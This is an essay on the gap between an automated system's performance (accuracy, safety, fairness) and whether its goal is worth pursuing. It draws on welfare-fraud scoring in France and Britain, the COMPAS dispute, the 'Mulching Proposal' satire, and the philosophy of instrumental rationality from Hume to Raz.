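# Whether an automated system's objectives can be justified, as distinct from whether it meets them

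## Two questions to ask of an automated system

An automated system's objective is justified if the goal people give the system is worth pursuing. Whether the system meets that goal is a separate question. An automated system here means software that decides cases, or helps officials decide them, by applying fixed rules or statistical predictions. Benefit agencies use such software to choose which claims to check, and courts use it to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit a new offence before trial.

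People who evaluate automated systems mostly ask how well they work: how often the predictions are right, how much harm the mistakes do, and whether the mistakes affect some groups more than others. A system can do well on all of these measures and still serve a goal that nobody should pursue. The question of whether anything can settle a goal's worth belongs to the philosophy of means and ends, the study of measurement and optimisation, and the law, which sometimes requires a public body to show that its aim is proper.

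### Objectives, proxies and ends

An assigned objective is the goal that designers, owners or users give a system, in words or as a formula. A benefit office, for example, might give its software the objective "Find the claims we have overpaid." Engineers often turn an objective in words into an objective function, a formula that gives every possible result a number, and design the system to make that number as large or as small as possible. A crude objective function for the benefit office would count mistakes, adding one for each overpaid claim the software misses and one for each correctly paid claim it flags.

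People often can't measure what they want directly, so they use a proxy, a measurable substitute. France's family-benefit offices, for example, pay 13.8 million households a month, and their stated aim is to pay each household the right amount at the right time, according to Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), a technical note from the national fund that heads the network. But the fund's scoring model predicts only whether a file contains an overpayment of at least €600 that has run for at least six months. The six-month condition is meant to keep inspectors away from errors that would have resolved themselves.

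A means is something people do or use for the sake of something else, and an end is what they do it for. The same thing can be both. An office flags claims to find overpayments, looks for overpayments to recover money, and recovers money, perhaps, to support other people in need. A final end is something people seek for its own sake and not only as a means. If the office wants to relieve hardship whether or not doing so brings any further benefit, relieving hardship is a final end.

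A performance assessment is any test of how well a system meets its assigned objective, including the usual tests of accuracy, safety and fairness. To justify an objective, someone has to show that it is worth pursuing, or at least permissible, and not only that a system can meet it.

### A benefit office with 10,000 claims

Suppose a welfare office has 10,000 claims and has overpaid 200 of them. That share is realistic for some benefits. *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), from the British Department for Work and Pensions, estimates that 2 in 100 State Pension claims are overpaid. The office installs software that flags 400 claims for checking, and 160 of those were overpaid.

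| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpaid | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Not overpaid | 240 | 9,560 | 9,800 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of overpaid claims that the system finds, 160 of 200, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 160 of 400, or 40%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound claims that the system flags, 240 of 9,800, or about 2.4%. Accuracy, in the statistical sense, is the share of all claims that the system classifies correctly, 9,720 of 10,000, or 97.2%.

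The accuracy figure is less impressive beside that of software that flags nobody, which would miss all 200 overpayments but still score 98% by getting the other 9,800 claims right. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the medical example of a skin-cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. This kind of score falls as the problem being looked for becomes more common. DWP puts the overpaid share of Universal Credit claims at 21 in 100, so flagging nobody would be right only 79% of the time.

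Accuracy also gives the two kinds of mistake equal weight. If the office decides that missing an overpayment is *w* times as bad as flagging a sound claim, the system's mistakes have a total weight of 240 + 40*w*, compared with 200*w* for flagging nobody, so the system does better only if *w* is greater than 1.5. Counting claims cannot determine *w*, which depends on what the checks are for and how they affect the people who go through them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that even assuming such a number exists is a value judgement, since in the melanoma case it means weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service.

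Safety tests measure how often and how badly a system harms people while it does its job, and check whether the harm stays within some limit. At the benefit office, a tester might count the households that lose a rightful payment because of a wrong flag, or check what the software does with an incomplete record. Somebody has to decide this limit too. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that neither the Act nor any adopted standard gives a figure. The European Commission interprets accuracy in that rule as a system's ability to do the task its designers built it for, taking into account risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the rule starts from the system's intended purpose.

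Fairness tests usually compare groups. The best-known dispute is over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict re-offending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not re-offend, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) reports these false-positive rates and argues against using equal rates as a measure of fairness, but the test remains common.

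The benefit office's software can easily pass a test of fairness between groups. If the claims are split into two groups of 5,000, each with 100 overpayments and 200 flags, of which 80 are right, then recall is 80% and the false-positive rate about 2.4% in both groups. The example satisfies all three of the criteria that *The Fairness Field Guide* takes as representative: the software flags the same share of each group (independence), it makes errors at the same rates in both (separation), and its flags are equally likely to be right in both (sufficiency).

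Real groups seldom match this closely. If 150 of the overpayments fell in one group and 50 in the other, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 50% in the first group and about 25% in the second. Something similar happens in France. Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025) records long overpayments in 31% of single parents' files, against 18% of files overall, and single parents account for 43% of the top 5% of scores under the model then in use. No algorithm can meet every fairness criterion at once, so somebody has to choose among them, as a participant observed in Cnaf's *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025).

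The French score is now before the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court. La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group and one of the challengers, writes in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) that an internal study from 2025 recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects. Cnaf defends its choice of variables in a technical note, arguing that finding overpayments and paying people correctly is a legitimate aim and that the score is a necessary and appropriate means to it. So a dispute that began over the treatment of groups now also concerns whether the score's objective is justified.

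### The same scores, the opposite task

Another office could use software for the opposite job, finding claimants who should be getting more money. Of its 10,000 claims, 200 are underpaid. The software flags 400 claims and is right about 160. Recall, precision, the false-positive rate and accuracy are the same as before, the two groups fare equally well, and flagging nobody would again give 98% accuracy. Nobody could tell from these scores which of the two tasks is worth doing, or whether either is.

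The effect of a flag on the person who gets it has changed. A mistaken flag in the hunt for overpayments puts a household through an investigation, while one in the search for people who are missing out may lead to a needless letter. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) includes this in a small model in which each person has their own payoffs from a false positive and a false negative. Greater accuracy therefore need not leave people better off. For example, a college applicant would rather be wrongly admitted than rightly rejected, and a defendant who would accurately be scored as high risk would rather have an inaccurate score.

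Both tasks exist outside the example. DWP estimates that in the financial year ending 2026 it overpaid £9.9 billion, or 3.2% of spending, and underpaid £1.2 billion through official error. DWP's *Unfulfilled eligibility in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that existing claimants could be getting another £3.7 billion if they had reported their circumstances accurately. The department used to count that sum as underpayment, but stopped because, under benefit law, people are not eligible for an increase until they have supplied the right information. Who counts as "owed" money therefore depends on a definition. The Welsh Government's *Review of the local authority data led benefit take up pilot* (2026) describes a data tool, the Low-income family tracker, that councils in Wales can use to find residents who are missing out on their entitlements.

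A careful evaluation can cover only one of these tasks. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) examines whether DWP has an effective approach to overpayments, and states that the work did not cover underpayments. That is a reasonable scope for an audit, but a good result would not be evidence about how to divide effort between overpayments and underpayments.

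The French ethics committee raised that issue in October 2025, when it asked why the model looks only for overpayments even though errors also cause underpayments. Cnaf answered that claimants or the offices themselves eventually correct 90% of underpayments, compared with 40% of overpayments. In its technical note, Cnaf adds that overpayments are more common, and that inspectors examine the whole file, so a quarter of the money corrected in checks goes to claimants.

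This is a real reason for the objective, and it comes from outside the performance figures. The indicators Cnaf uses to judge the model, such as the share of checked files with an overpayment and the average sums found, would be the same whether or not anyone found the reason convincing. The answer shows where more errors remain, but that justifies the objective only if an uncorrected euro matters equally whether it was overpaid or underpaid, and a family may feel the loss of €600 far more than the state does. The committee also heard a request to address the problem of people not claiming benefits they could claim, as an essential counterweight to the search for overpayments, and Cnaf agreed to give part of its December meeting to access to rights.

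### Missed targets, poor proxies and bad goals

A system can fail by missing its target. Amsterdam tried hard to build a fair model for detecting welfare fraud. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city revised the model after tests showed bias, then scrapped it because some biases, including one against women, remained in a live pilot. The project overview on openresearch.amsterdam records that the council backed the decision to stop after a technical session on how the model worked and the results of its evaluation. The model fell short of the city's own standards, and ordinary tests were enough to show this.

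A system can meet its target even when the target is a poor proxy for the goal. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) discusses models that predict re-arrest because nobody can observe all crime. Police arrest some groups more readily than others for similar conduct, so a model that is accurate about arrests can be quite inaccurate about crime. Medical cost is a similar proxy for ill health, and it understates how sick black patients are where they receive worse care. Fairness metrics can also be poor proxies. Under Goodhart's law, a measure loses its worth once people aim at it. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) finds that forcing software to satisfy a fairness metric often fails to produce the fair outcome the metric is meant to represent, and can harm the people it should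 protect.

Coston and colleagues call a model valid if it closely reflects the concept that its designer intends to measure. This test is demanding, but it takes the designer's intention as given. Even a model that predicted re-offending perfectly would not settle whether a court should detain people for offences they have not yet committed. In the same framework, they ask separately whether a system's goals fit the collective values of the people with a stake in it. This question comes closer to whether the goal is worthwhile, but it does not assess those values themselves.

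It is not always obvious whether a fault lies in the proxy or in the goal. If the French offices want every household to receive the right amount, a score for overpayments alone is a partial proxy, and a critic could ask for a better one. If they want to recover money, the score is a good proxy, and any objection has to be to the goal.

An automated system can meet its goal and still be unjustified because the goal itself is bad. A welfare office might ask for software to find claimants who would abandon a rightful claim if they had to fill in one more form, so that it can save money by sending them the form. The software might find 160 out of 200 such people, treat two groups alike, and measure exactly what the office wanted. Better data would make it more harmful, because it would find more of the people who would give up.

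*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, argues that people should ask whether anyone should deploy a system at all before they ask how evenly it treats groups. For example, equalising the error rates of facial analysis between racial groups does not address the fear that the technology will serve oppression. Critics have often attacked such systems for bias because that case is easier to make. The chapter warns that this can backfire, since many firms can fairly easily equalise their decisions between groups without addressing the original objection.

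## Why good performance does not show that a goal is worth pursuing

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) is a satire in the form of an ordinary conference report. In it, researchers make an algorithm fair but leave its terrible goal untouched. The algorithm serves an invented company, Logan-Nolan Industries, that turns old people into food.

### A fair way to turn people into food

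The company starts with volunteers, pays their families, and sells the product as a substitute for hash browns, bananas and butter. It hopes to ease both the loss of farmland and the ageing of the population. When volunteers run short, it writes software to choose people. The software searches social media and communications data for people with few social ties, then checks their photographs for those who look older than 60, and drones collect the people who match.

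Focus groups dislike the idea, so the company asks researchers for help. The researchers assess whether the algorithm is fair, accountable and transparent, a standard that many academics and technology firms endorse. To test fairness, they run the software on 900 photographs of employees and their relatives and compare how often it selects people of different races and genders. The rates range from 0.7% to 44.6%, with the highest for white men, and the researchers call this bias unacceptable. After the engineers add data on 3,000 more people, particularly women, trans people and people of colour, the rates range from 41.2% to 56.9%.

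The satire gives figures for 30 groups, including these five ("cisgender" means not transgender):

| Group | Selected before the repair | Selected after it |
|---|---|---|
| White cisgender men | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| Latino cisgender men | 16.9% | 56.9% |
| African-American cisgender women | 11.2% | 51.1% |
| White non-binary people | 1.1% | 41.2% |
| Hawaiian and Pacific Islander non-binary people | 0.7% | 47.0% |
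| Simple average of all 30 groups | 9.0% | 49.6% |

The repair leaves white cisgender men at the same risk as before and raises the risk for every other group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes a milder version of this in real software, called "levelling down". Many methods for making a model fair close the gap between groups partly by making the model work less well for the group it served best, even when this doesn't help the other groups.

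A strict auditor might still object to the new figures. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports that audits of hiring software mainly check the "four-fifths rule", which says one group's success rate should be at least 80% of another's. If success means escaping the drones, Latino cisgender men succeed 43.1% of the time and white non-binary people 58.8%, a ratio of about 73%, which is below the threshold. The company could pass by selecting more people from the five groups with the lowest selection rates.

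For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to say whether it has made a mistake. Anyone who objects in time can talk to a human operator, who confirms or reverses the decision. Relatives have 30 days to appeal afterwards, and if they win, the company offers them another old person at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists the variables behind the decision, such as the number of Christmas cards the person received from relatives. The public can also try the model on a website, which gives the company more data.

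Keyes and colleagues end their satire by raising objections to their own work. The objections are that the researchers treated a moral problem as a fault in implementation and never asked whether killing old people is wrong in principle, that their collaboration gave the company scientific approval, and that they reduced ethics to a checklist. The narrators dismiss these objections because, if they were true, the whole framework of fairness, accountability and transparency would be insufficient. A sequel, *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026), updates the satire with a language model that users can steer towards any human values they like.

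The satire's figures are invented, so they cannot show how often real audits overlook a bad goal. But the satire is a counterexample to the general claim that a fair, accountable and transparent algorithm is an ethical one, and one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. A defender of audits could reply that this audit is a poor one. The researchers compare races and genders but not ages, although the software selects only people it judges to be over 60. They report how often it selects people, but not whether those people really are old and friendless. Ten seconds is also too short for an appeal. The company could fix all of this by selecting young people too, publishing its error rates, and allowing a month and a lawyer for each appeal. The appeal would still consider only whether the person met the criteria.

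### The argument in three steps

The reasoning behind the satire can be set out like this:

1. Performance assessments score a system against its assigned objective, or compare how it treats different groups.
2. Two systems can get the same scores although one has a worthy goal and the other does not.
3. Evidence that fits both cases equally well cannot decide between them.

If all three are true, performance assessments cannot settle whether a goal is worth pursuing.

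Most current assessments measure whether a system meets its goal, not whether the goal is worth pursuing. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute, adopts a definition of validation as confirming that a system meets the requirements for "a specific intended use". Mittelstadt and colleagues find that most work on fair machine learning defines fairness as a smaller gap between groups. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) adds that many measures of unfairness ignore the harms and benefits a system might bring.

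There are exceptions. The NIST framework also makes everyone involved responsible for deciding whether AI is an appropriate or necessary tool for a given purpose, and says that the decision to deploy it should take account of costs and benefits. Most of this is about whether AI suits the purpose, but anyone who weighs benefits has to decide what counts as one. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equal rates with minimum ones, so that a cancer-screening model, for example, would have to find at least a certain share of the cancers in every group. Whether the model meets the minimum for a group depends on how well that group fares, regardless of the others. If the mulching audit had set a maximum death rate for each group, the repair would have made the audit's results worse.

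A single example would prove the claim that a good and a bad system can share the same scores, and the two benefit offices, one looking for overpaid claims and the other for underpaid ones, come close to providing one. But their scores match only because testers record so few things, and would differ if testers also recorded what happens to a household after a flag. Most philosophers accept that two situations cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some other way, so testers who could measure everything would never find a good system and a bad one with the same results. They would still have to decide which differences mattered. The claim is therefore true of any realistic set of scores, but not of every possible description of a system.

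The claim about evidence is a matter of probability. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a test result on the odds that a goal is worthy:

*odds after the result = odds before it × (chance of this result if the goal is worthy ÷ chance of this result if it is not)*

If the result is equally likely either way, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. But a single pair of systems with matching scores does not show that the fraction is 1. A thermometer is useful for diagnosing flu even though someone with flu and someone who has just run a race can both have a temperature of 38.5°C. So the example shows that good scores do not prove a goal worthy, but it leaves open whether they are evidence for it.

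Good scores might be weak evidence that a goal is worthy if organisations that test carefully also choose their goals carefully. Suppose that 60% of systems with worthy goals pass a demanding audit, and 30% of systems with unworthy ones do. A pass would then double the odds that the goal is worthy. But to find those percentages, someone would first have to sort the goals into worthy and unworthy by some other means. A pass would also become weaker evidence once companies learned to use audits as advertising. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which presents a more efficient way to audit language models for fairness, warns that a company could use the method to give false reassurance, or test only the measures on which it does well.

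Test results can also bear on a goal's worth by showing the harm done in pursuing it. A benefit office that learns that 240 of its 400 investigations fell on households with sound claims might decide that the search is not worth the distress. The figures would lead it to reconsider the objective only because it already had a view about how much distress the recovered money could justify. Performance figures can therefore inform a decision about a goal's worth, but they cannot settle it without some judgement of value from elsewhere.

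### Can a safety test reject a goal?

The most serious objection is that safety and fairness are substantive standards, which a system can fail whatever its designers intended. A machine that kills people is not safe for them, so the mulching system would have failed a proper safety test without any debate about its purpose.

Whether that is right depends on what the testers mean by safety. Engineers who test a weapon for safety look for accidents, such as a shell that goes off in the barrel. They do not count the deaths of the people the weapon is aimed at. By this standard, the mulching plant is safe if its workers go home uninjured. A wider test would count every death the plant causes, including the intended ones, and the plant would fail. The usual reply is that anyone who applies the wider test has already started to judge the purpose, because they reject the company's view of which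 deaths count as a success.

This reply is partly right, because most limits on harm depend on the system's purpose. Patients and surgeons accept a risk of death in a heart operation that they would not accept in a cosmetic one, so a tester who knew only the death rate could not say whether it was too high. To check whether a verdict depends on the purpose, a tester can keep the measured results the same and change what the system is for. If the verdict changes, the test includes a judgement about the purpose.

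Some verdicts would stay the same whatever the aim. Most people think it wrong to kill someone who has not agreed to die, whether the killer wants food, money or scientific knowledge. The mulching company ultimately aims to produce more food, which would be good, and a tester can reject its scheme without disputing that. A safety test with an absolute limit can therefore show that an assigned objective is impermissible, and to that extent the objection succeeds.

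Keeping within a limit on deaths and injuries does not help show that an objective is worthwhile. A benefit office that sends out extra forms so that people will abandon rightful claims might stay within any reasonable limit of this kind. Testers could rule out that goal by adding a limit on lost income, and could then add limits on humiliation, lost privacy and wasted public money. Each limit would rule out more bad goals, but each would also rest on a view about what people owe one another, which the testers would have to defend by some means other than measurement.

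### Is the claim true by definition?

A critic could object that this conclusion is true only by definition. If a performance assessment is defined as a test that does not judge the goal, then it follows trivially that no performance assessment can judge a goal.

Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, asks why people should go on learning once AI can do their work, and imagines an AI that carries out any task without errors, bias or danger. Somebody would still have to choose the tasks. A city might plan its streets for traffic flow, pedestrian safety or lower emissions, and a perfectly accurate model could serve any of these aims. Yao also separates safety from legitimacy, since an agency could classify every benefit claim correctly under a rule that claimants could not challenge. But Yao stipulates at the start that the imagined AI has no authority over purposes,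 and says that a system that chose legitimate ends would no longer be merely executing tasks. The conclusion that perfect execution does not settle which ends to pursue therefore follows partly from what Yao means by execution.

Which tests people run, and what they conclude from them, are factual questions that definitions cannot settle. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, distinguish a concept such as fairness from the formula that researchers use to measure it. They point out that people disagree about what fairness is, and that many disputes over formulas are really disputes about values, which the mathematics makes harder for the people affected to join. A machine that kills the lonely is grossly unfair in the everyday sense of the word, even though it is fair by the formula in the satire. Someone who reads that a system "passed a fairness audit" can easily take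 a result about the formula to mean that the system is fair in the everyday sense.

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), an essay for a 2026 collection, Arvind Narayanan writes that the industry selling software to screen job applicants uses bias audits as one of its selling points. As far as he knows, no vendor has let independent auditors check whether its product can predict how well people will do a job. The audits therefore leave out even the performance test that would matter most to an employer.

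### Why failure counts for more than success

Poor performance can be reason enough not to use a system, but good performance is not enough to justify using one. Raji and colleagues observe that people can weigh a product's benefits and drawbacks only if it works, and that a product that does not work should not be on the market. They studied 283 reported failures of automated systems between 2012 and 2021. In one, Michigan's MiDAS software falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment-benefit fraud. One of those people, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. People can agree that nobody should use software like this, whether they want a harsh or a lenient policy on fraud.

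A system is worth using only if its goal is at least permissible, it serves that goal well enough, its burdens are not too heavy, and there is no clearly better way to do the job. The case for using the system fails if any of these conditions is not met, so showing that one is met still leaves the other three to be established.

Critics also have practical reasons to attack a system's performance. Raji and colleagues point out that claims about whether a product works are often easier to measure and harder to dispute than claims about its ethics. American law also already provides remedies for products that do not work, including rules on deceptive advertising, warranties and liability for defects. But a complaint about errors, like one about bias, may no longer apply once the system improves, even if the critics mainly object to its goal. In Britain, the Home Office cancelled visas after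 a contractor used voice recognition to look for cheating in English tests. The contractor classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, and experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. If the true rate was 1%, much of the complaint about accuracy no longer holds, but it is still an open question whether a government should remove people from the country because of a voice match.

Failure does not always show whether a system or its goal is justified either. A weak system may still be better than what an office did before. A system can also miss its objective and do good by accident, as when a benefit inspector follows up a mistaken flag for overpayment and finds that the family is owed money. When the goal is bad, failure is better than success. A mulching drone that never finds anybody is better than one that does, but its poor record gives the company a reason to build a more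 effective drone rather than give up the goal.

The exception is a task that no system could do. Raji and colleagues give the example of software that is supposed to detect criminality from a person's face. Faces carry no such information, so better engineering will not help, and the objective has to be abandoned. They admit that such arguments can rest on contested philosophical claims and are then hard to use in practice without evidence of more ordinary failures.

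Raji and colleagues also argue that many critics who debate a system's goals assume that it works, so they worry about what it might do if it worked too well and overlook the harm that broken products already cause. Checking first whether a system works was good advice in 2022, and it still is wherever a vendor's claims have gone unchecked. But that advice concerns which question to ask first, and as systems become more capable, fewer projects with bad goals will fail because the system doesn't work.

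### The critics of fixing bias

In *The Seductive Diversion of "Solving" Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum argued against concentrating on bias. They complained that the aim is always to fix AI systems and "never to use a different system or no system at all" (quoted in Raicu's *False Dilemmas*, a reply from the same month). They were not surprised that many prominent critics of bias had the support of companies such as Facebook and Microsoft, because a company can fix a biased product and keep selling it. They wanted people to ask which systems deserve to be built, which problems most need attention, and who decides.

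In *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability* (LPE Project, 2019), the law professor Frank Pasquale describes a first wave of researchers who set out to improve existing systems, and a second wave who ask whether anyone should use those systems at all, and who should govern them. One of his examples is lending by mobile phone in Kenya, where lenders sometimes charge as much as 100% interest a year. A first-wave researcher might check that the credit score behind the loans treats groups equally, while a second-wave researcher would ask whether access to such debt helps poor people. In a companion essay, *Odd Numbers* (Real Life), he recalls a discussion of Chinese schools that filmed pupils' faces and sent teachers daily reports on who was paying attention. Pasquale did not want anyone to collect the data, whatever the benefits for learning. He also criticises a 2016 talk of his own for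 concentrating on making Uber's ratings of its drivers fairer and saying too little about how closely a firm should watch its workers.

ProPublica found that COMPAS, a score that predicts re-offending, had unequal error rates across racial groups. Narayanan asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity. One could still object that locking people up for crimes they have not committed fails to respect them as responsible agents. This objection applies to every defendant, however the state treats the others, so comparing how groups are treated would not reveal the problem.

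His "category error" is broader than a mistake about goals. In his view, justice is a property of an organisation's whole way of making decisions, including its officials, its appeals and its effects on people's lives, and the statistics of one algorithm are little evidence of it. When employers use software to avoid admitting that their hiring process is broken, he calls the software a bandage, and an attempt to make it fair "a bandage for a bandage". He still sees a use for measurement, and cites research by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail does such serious harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and the researchers concluded that no existing tool could identify people who posed such a risk. Their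 study bears on whether the goal is worthwhile because it measures how much people value liberty, which no test of the tool's accuracy would include, but it assumes that a survey is a good guide to what liberty is worth.

### The case for fixing bias anyway

Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, thinks that Powles and Nissenbaum offer a false choice. Courts, employers and welfare agencies are already using biased algorithms on large numbers of people. She writes that calling the repair of those algorithms a diversion is like telling firefighters to leave burning houses alone because urban planning matters more. Someone can reduce a tool's bias without agreeing that anyone should use it, and some people who do this work also campaign to keep such tools out of parts of life.

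Some evidence supports her. Narayanan lists a few cases in which pressure over discrimination led to changes. Facebook altered how it targets advertisements, Amazon scrapped a CV-screening tool that was biased against women, and British police changed a risk model that may have flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He considers such successes rare, but concedes that nobody has good evidence for the common claim that small repairs delay larger reforms, because it is hard to test. Pasquale's essay for the LPE Project treats improving systems and questioning whether they should exist as largely complementary, since the questioning can slow a system's introduction and give others time to improve it. He expects the two to conflict over facial recognition, where making the software work equally well for minorities may mean adding more of their faces to a police database.

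The comparison with firefighters holds for only some repairs. If engineers reduce the number of single parents whom a benefit office wrongly investigates, without raising anyone else's risk, those families are better off even if the office should never have started the search. But engineers could also equalise the rates by having the office investigate more of everyone else, as the mulching company did with its drones. That repair is an improvement only if the investigations were worth making.

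## Instrumental rationality and where means get their justification

A benefit check is a means, so whether it is worth making depends partly on its purpose. Philosophers study this dependence as instrumental rationality, or taking suitable means to one's ends, whatever they are. In *Instrumental Rationality*, Way gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for them to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to take no steps at all.

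Instrumental rationality mainly concerns the ends a person intends, not everything they desire. A person can rationally want both to finish a paper tonight and to see the last showing of a film, but it would be irrational to intend both while knowing there is time for only one. Instrumental rationality also doesn't require the most efficient means to an end. Flying may be the best way to get from London to Paris, but a slower route could make more sense for a traveller with friends to visit on the way.

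Instrumental rationality leaves open whether an end is worth having. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman who intends to start a nuclear war and knows that he has to press a button to do it. Pressing the button would fit his intentions, but whether he has a reason to press it depends on where reasons come from. On a desire-based theory, people have reason to do whatever best satisfies their strongest desires, so if he wants war above all else, he ought to press it. On a value-based theory, reasons depend on what is worth achieving, whether or not anyone wants it, so presumably he ought not to.

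### Hume on reason and desire

The desire-based view is inspired by the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who wrote in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a chapter of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". By passions he meant desires and emotions of all kinds, including gentle ones.

Hume argued that we discover only two kinds of thing by reasoning, relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and relations of cause and effect. Neither kind of discovery moves anyone to act unless they already care about something. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes and go on trading, and the arithmetic would not interest him otherwise. He also argued that a belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, whereas a passion such as anger represents nothing and so, like thirst,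 cannot be false.

Hume allowed that people call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when someone acts on it by means that will not work. Even then, he thought, the fault lies in the belief. Where there is no such mistake, reason can neither justify nor condemn what a person wants. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the ...".

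Hume's view still allows facts to change what people want. A person who longs for a fruit stops longing for it on learning that it tastes bad. Similarly, managers who want fraud software because they believe most overpayments are fraudulent might lose interest if they learned that most were honest mistakes. But data could not correct managers who simply want fewer people to receive benefits, because that desire does not rest on a factual mistake.

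Many philosophers think that Hume was more radical than his reputation, and that he denied that reason makes any demands on action, even the demand to take the means to one's ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats John Broome's example of a man in a burning hotel who intends to live and knows that the window is the only way out, but sits on the sill singing until the flames reach him. He has no false beliefs, so Hume has no grounds for calling him unreasonable. Yet he is plainly failing at something, and explaining what requires a principle that Hume did not supply.

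### How reasons pass from ends to means

On one view, the reasons for an end are also reasons for the means to it. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, calls his version the facilitative principle. It holds that people who have an undefeated reason to do something also have reason to follow any one of the plans that would make it possible. A reason is undefeated if there is no better reason against it.

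Raz's principle does not depend on what people want. He imagines Annabel, who cares only about her career and has a two-year-old child. Feeding the child is not one of her ends, but she still has a reason to do it, and therefore a reason to buy food. Conversely, if there is no reason to pursue an end, wanting it, however keenly, does not give someone a reason to take the means to it.

How much of the reason passes along is harder to say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects cases that cause trouble for simple answers:

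- Someone ought to take a job in Alaska and could fly there, but the flight costs more than the job would pay.
- Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book and can do so only if he accepts the invitation, but if he accepts he will almost certainly never write the review.
- A doctor is sure to give a drug that will relieve a patient's pain. A second drug would cancel the first and then combine with it to relieve the pain anyway, so there seems to be no reason to give it.

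A rough formula fits all of these:

*reason for the means = (increase in the chance of achieving the end × worth of the end) − cost of the means*

The flight costs too much, the professor's acceptance hardly increases the chance of a review, and the second drug does not increase the chance of relief at all.

Suppose that software raises a benefit office's chance of finding an overpayment from 10% to 80%, that finding it is worth 100 units, and that the search costs 20. The strength of the reason to use the software is 0.7 × 100 − 20, or 50. If finding the overpayment is worth nothing, the result is −20. If the office is looking for people who will abandon a rightful claim, and finding one is worth −100, the result is −90, and more accurate software would lower it further. A performance assessment can estimate the increase in the chance of success and some of the costs, but not how much the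 end is worth.

That worth may come from a further end, as when an office looks for overpayments to recover money. But some final end in the chain needs reasons of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if reasons only passed from ends to means, there would be none to pass on, and so no reasons for action at all. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can reason their way to such a final end.

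The principle also seems to leave some failures of rationality unexplained. Way considers a man who decides, against his better judgement, to have an affair with his neighbour's wife. He has no good reason to pursue the affair, yet he still seems irrational if he intends to have it and takes no steps towards it.

### Does a murderer have a reason to buy poison?

If whoever intends an end ought to take the means they believe necessary, people could create obligations for themselves just by making up their minds. Raz objects that a would-be murderer cannot give himself a reason to buy poison by making it his goal to kill someone. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping problem.

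An office that wants claimants to give up could likewise defend its software by pointing out that the software serves the office's objective. If adopting an objective were enough to create a reason to pursue it, every system that met its assigned objective would have some justification.

Broome and others reply that people have misread what the requirement covers. It has two possible readings:

*Narrow scope: if you intend the end and believe the means is necessary, then you ought to take the means.*

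*Wide scope: you ought to see to it that, if you intend the end and believe the means is necessary, you take the means.*

On the wide-scope reading, the murderer must avoid a combination: intending to kill, believing that he needs poison to do it, and not getting any. He can avoid it by buying poison or by giving up the murder, so it does not follow that he ought to buy the poison.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* sets out several objections to the wide-scope reading. Suppose that a ruler intends to stay in power, believes that he must kill a rival to do so, and is psychologically unable to give up either. Killing the rival is then his only way to comply with the requirement, so it seems he ought to do it after all. Michael Bratman answers that people should be consistent because consistency is part of governing themselves, and that someone who cannot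 revise an end is no longer governing himself in that matter. Another objection is that the wide-scope reading treats all ways of complying alike, although dropping an inconvenient belief about what works seems less rational than dropping the end.

Raz thinks that the wide-scope reading lets the murderer's reason back in. If someone has a reason to do one thing or another, doing either satisfies it, so they have a reason to do each. Critics reply that a hungry person has a reason to relieve their hunger, which either eating or suicide would do, but few people accept that hunger gives anyone a reason for suicide. One can insist that it does, and that people don't mention the reason because it is so heavily outweighed, but a defender of the wide-scope reading could then say the same about the poison.

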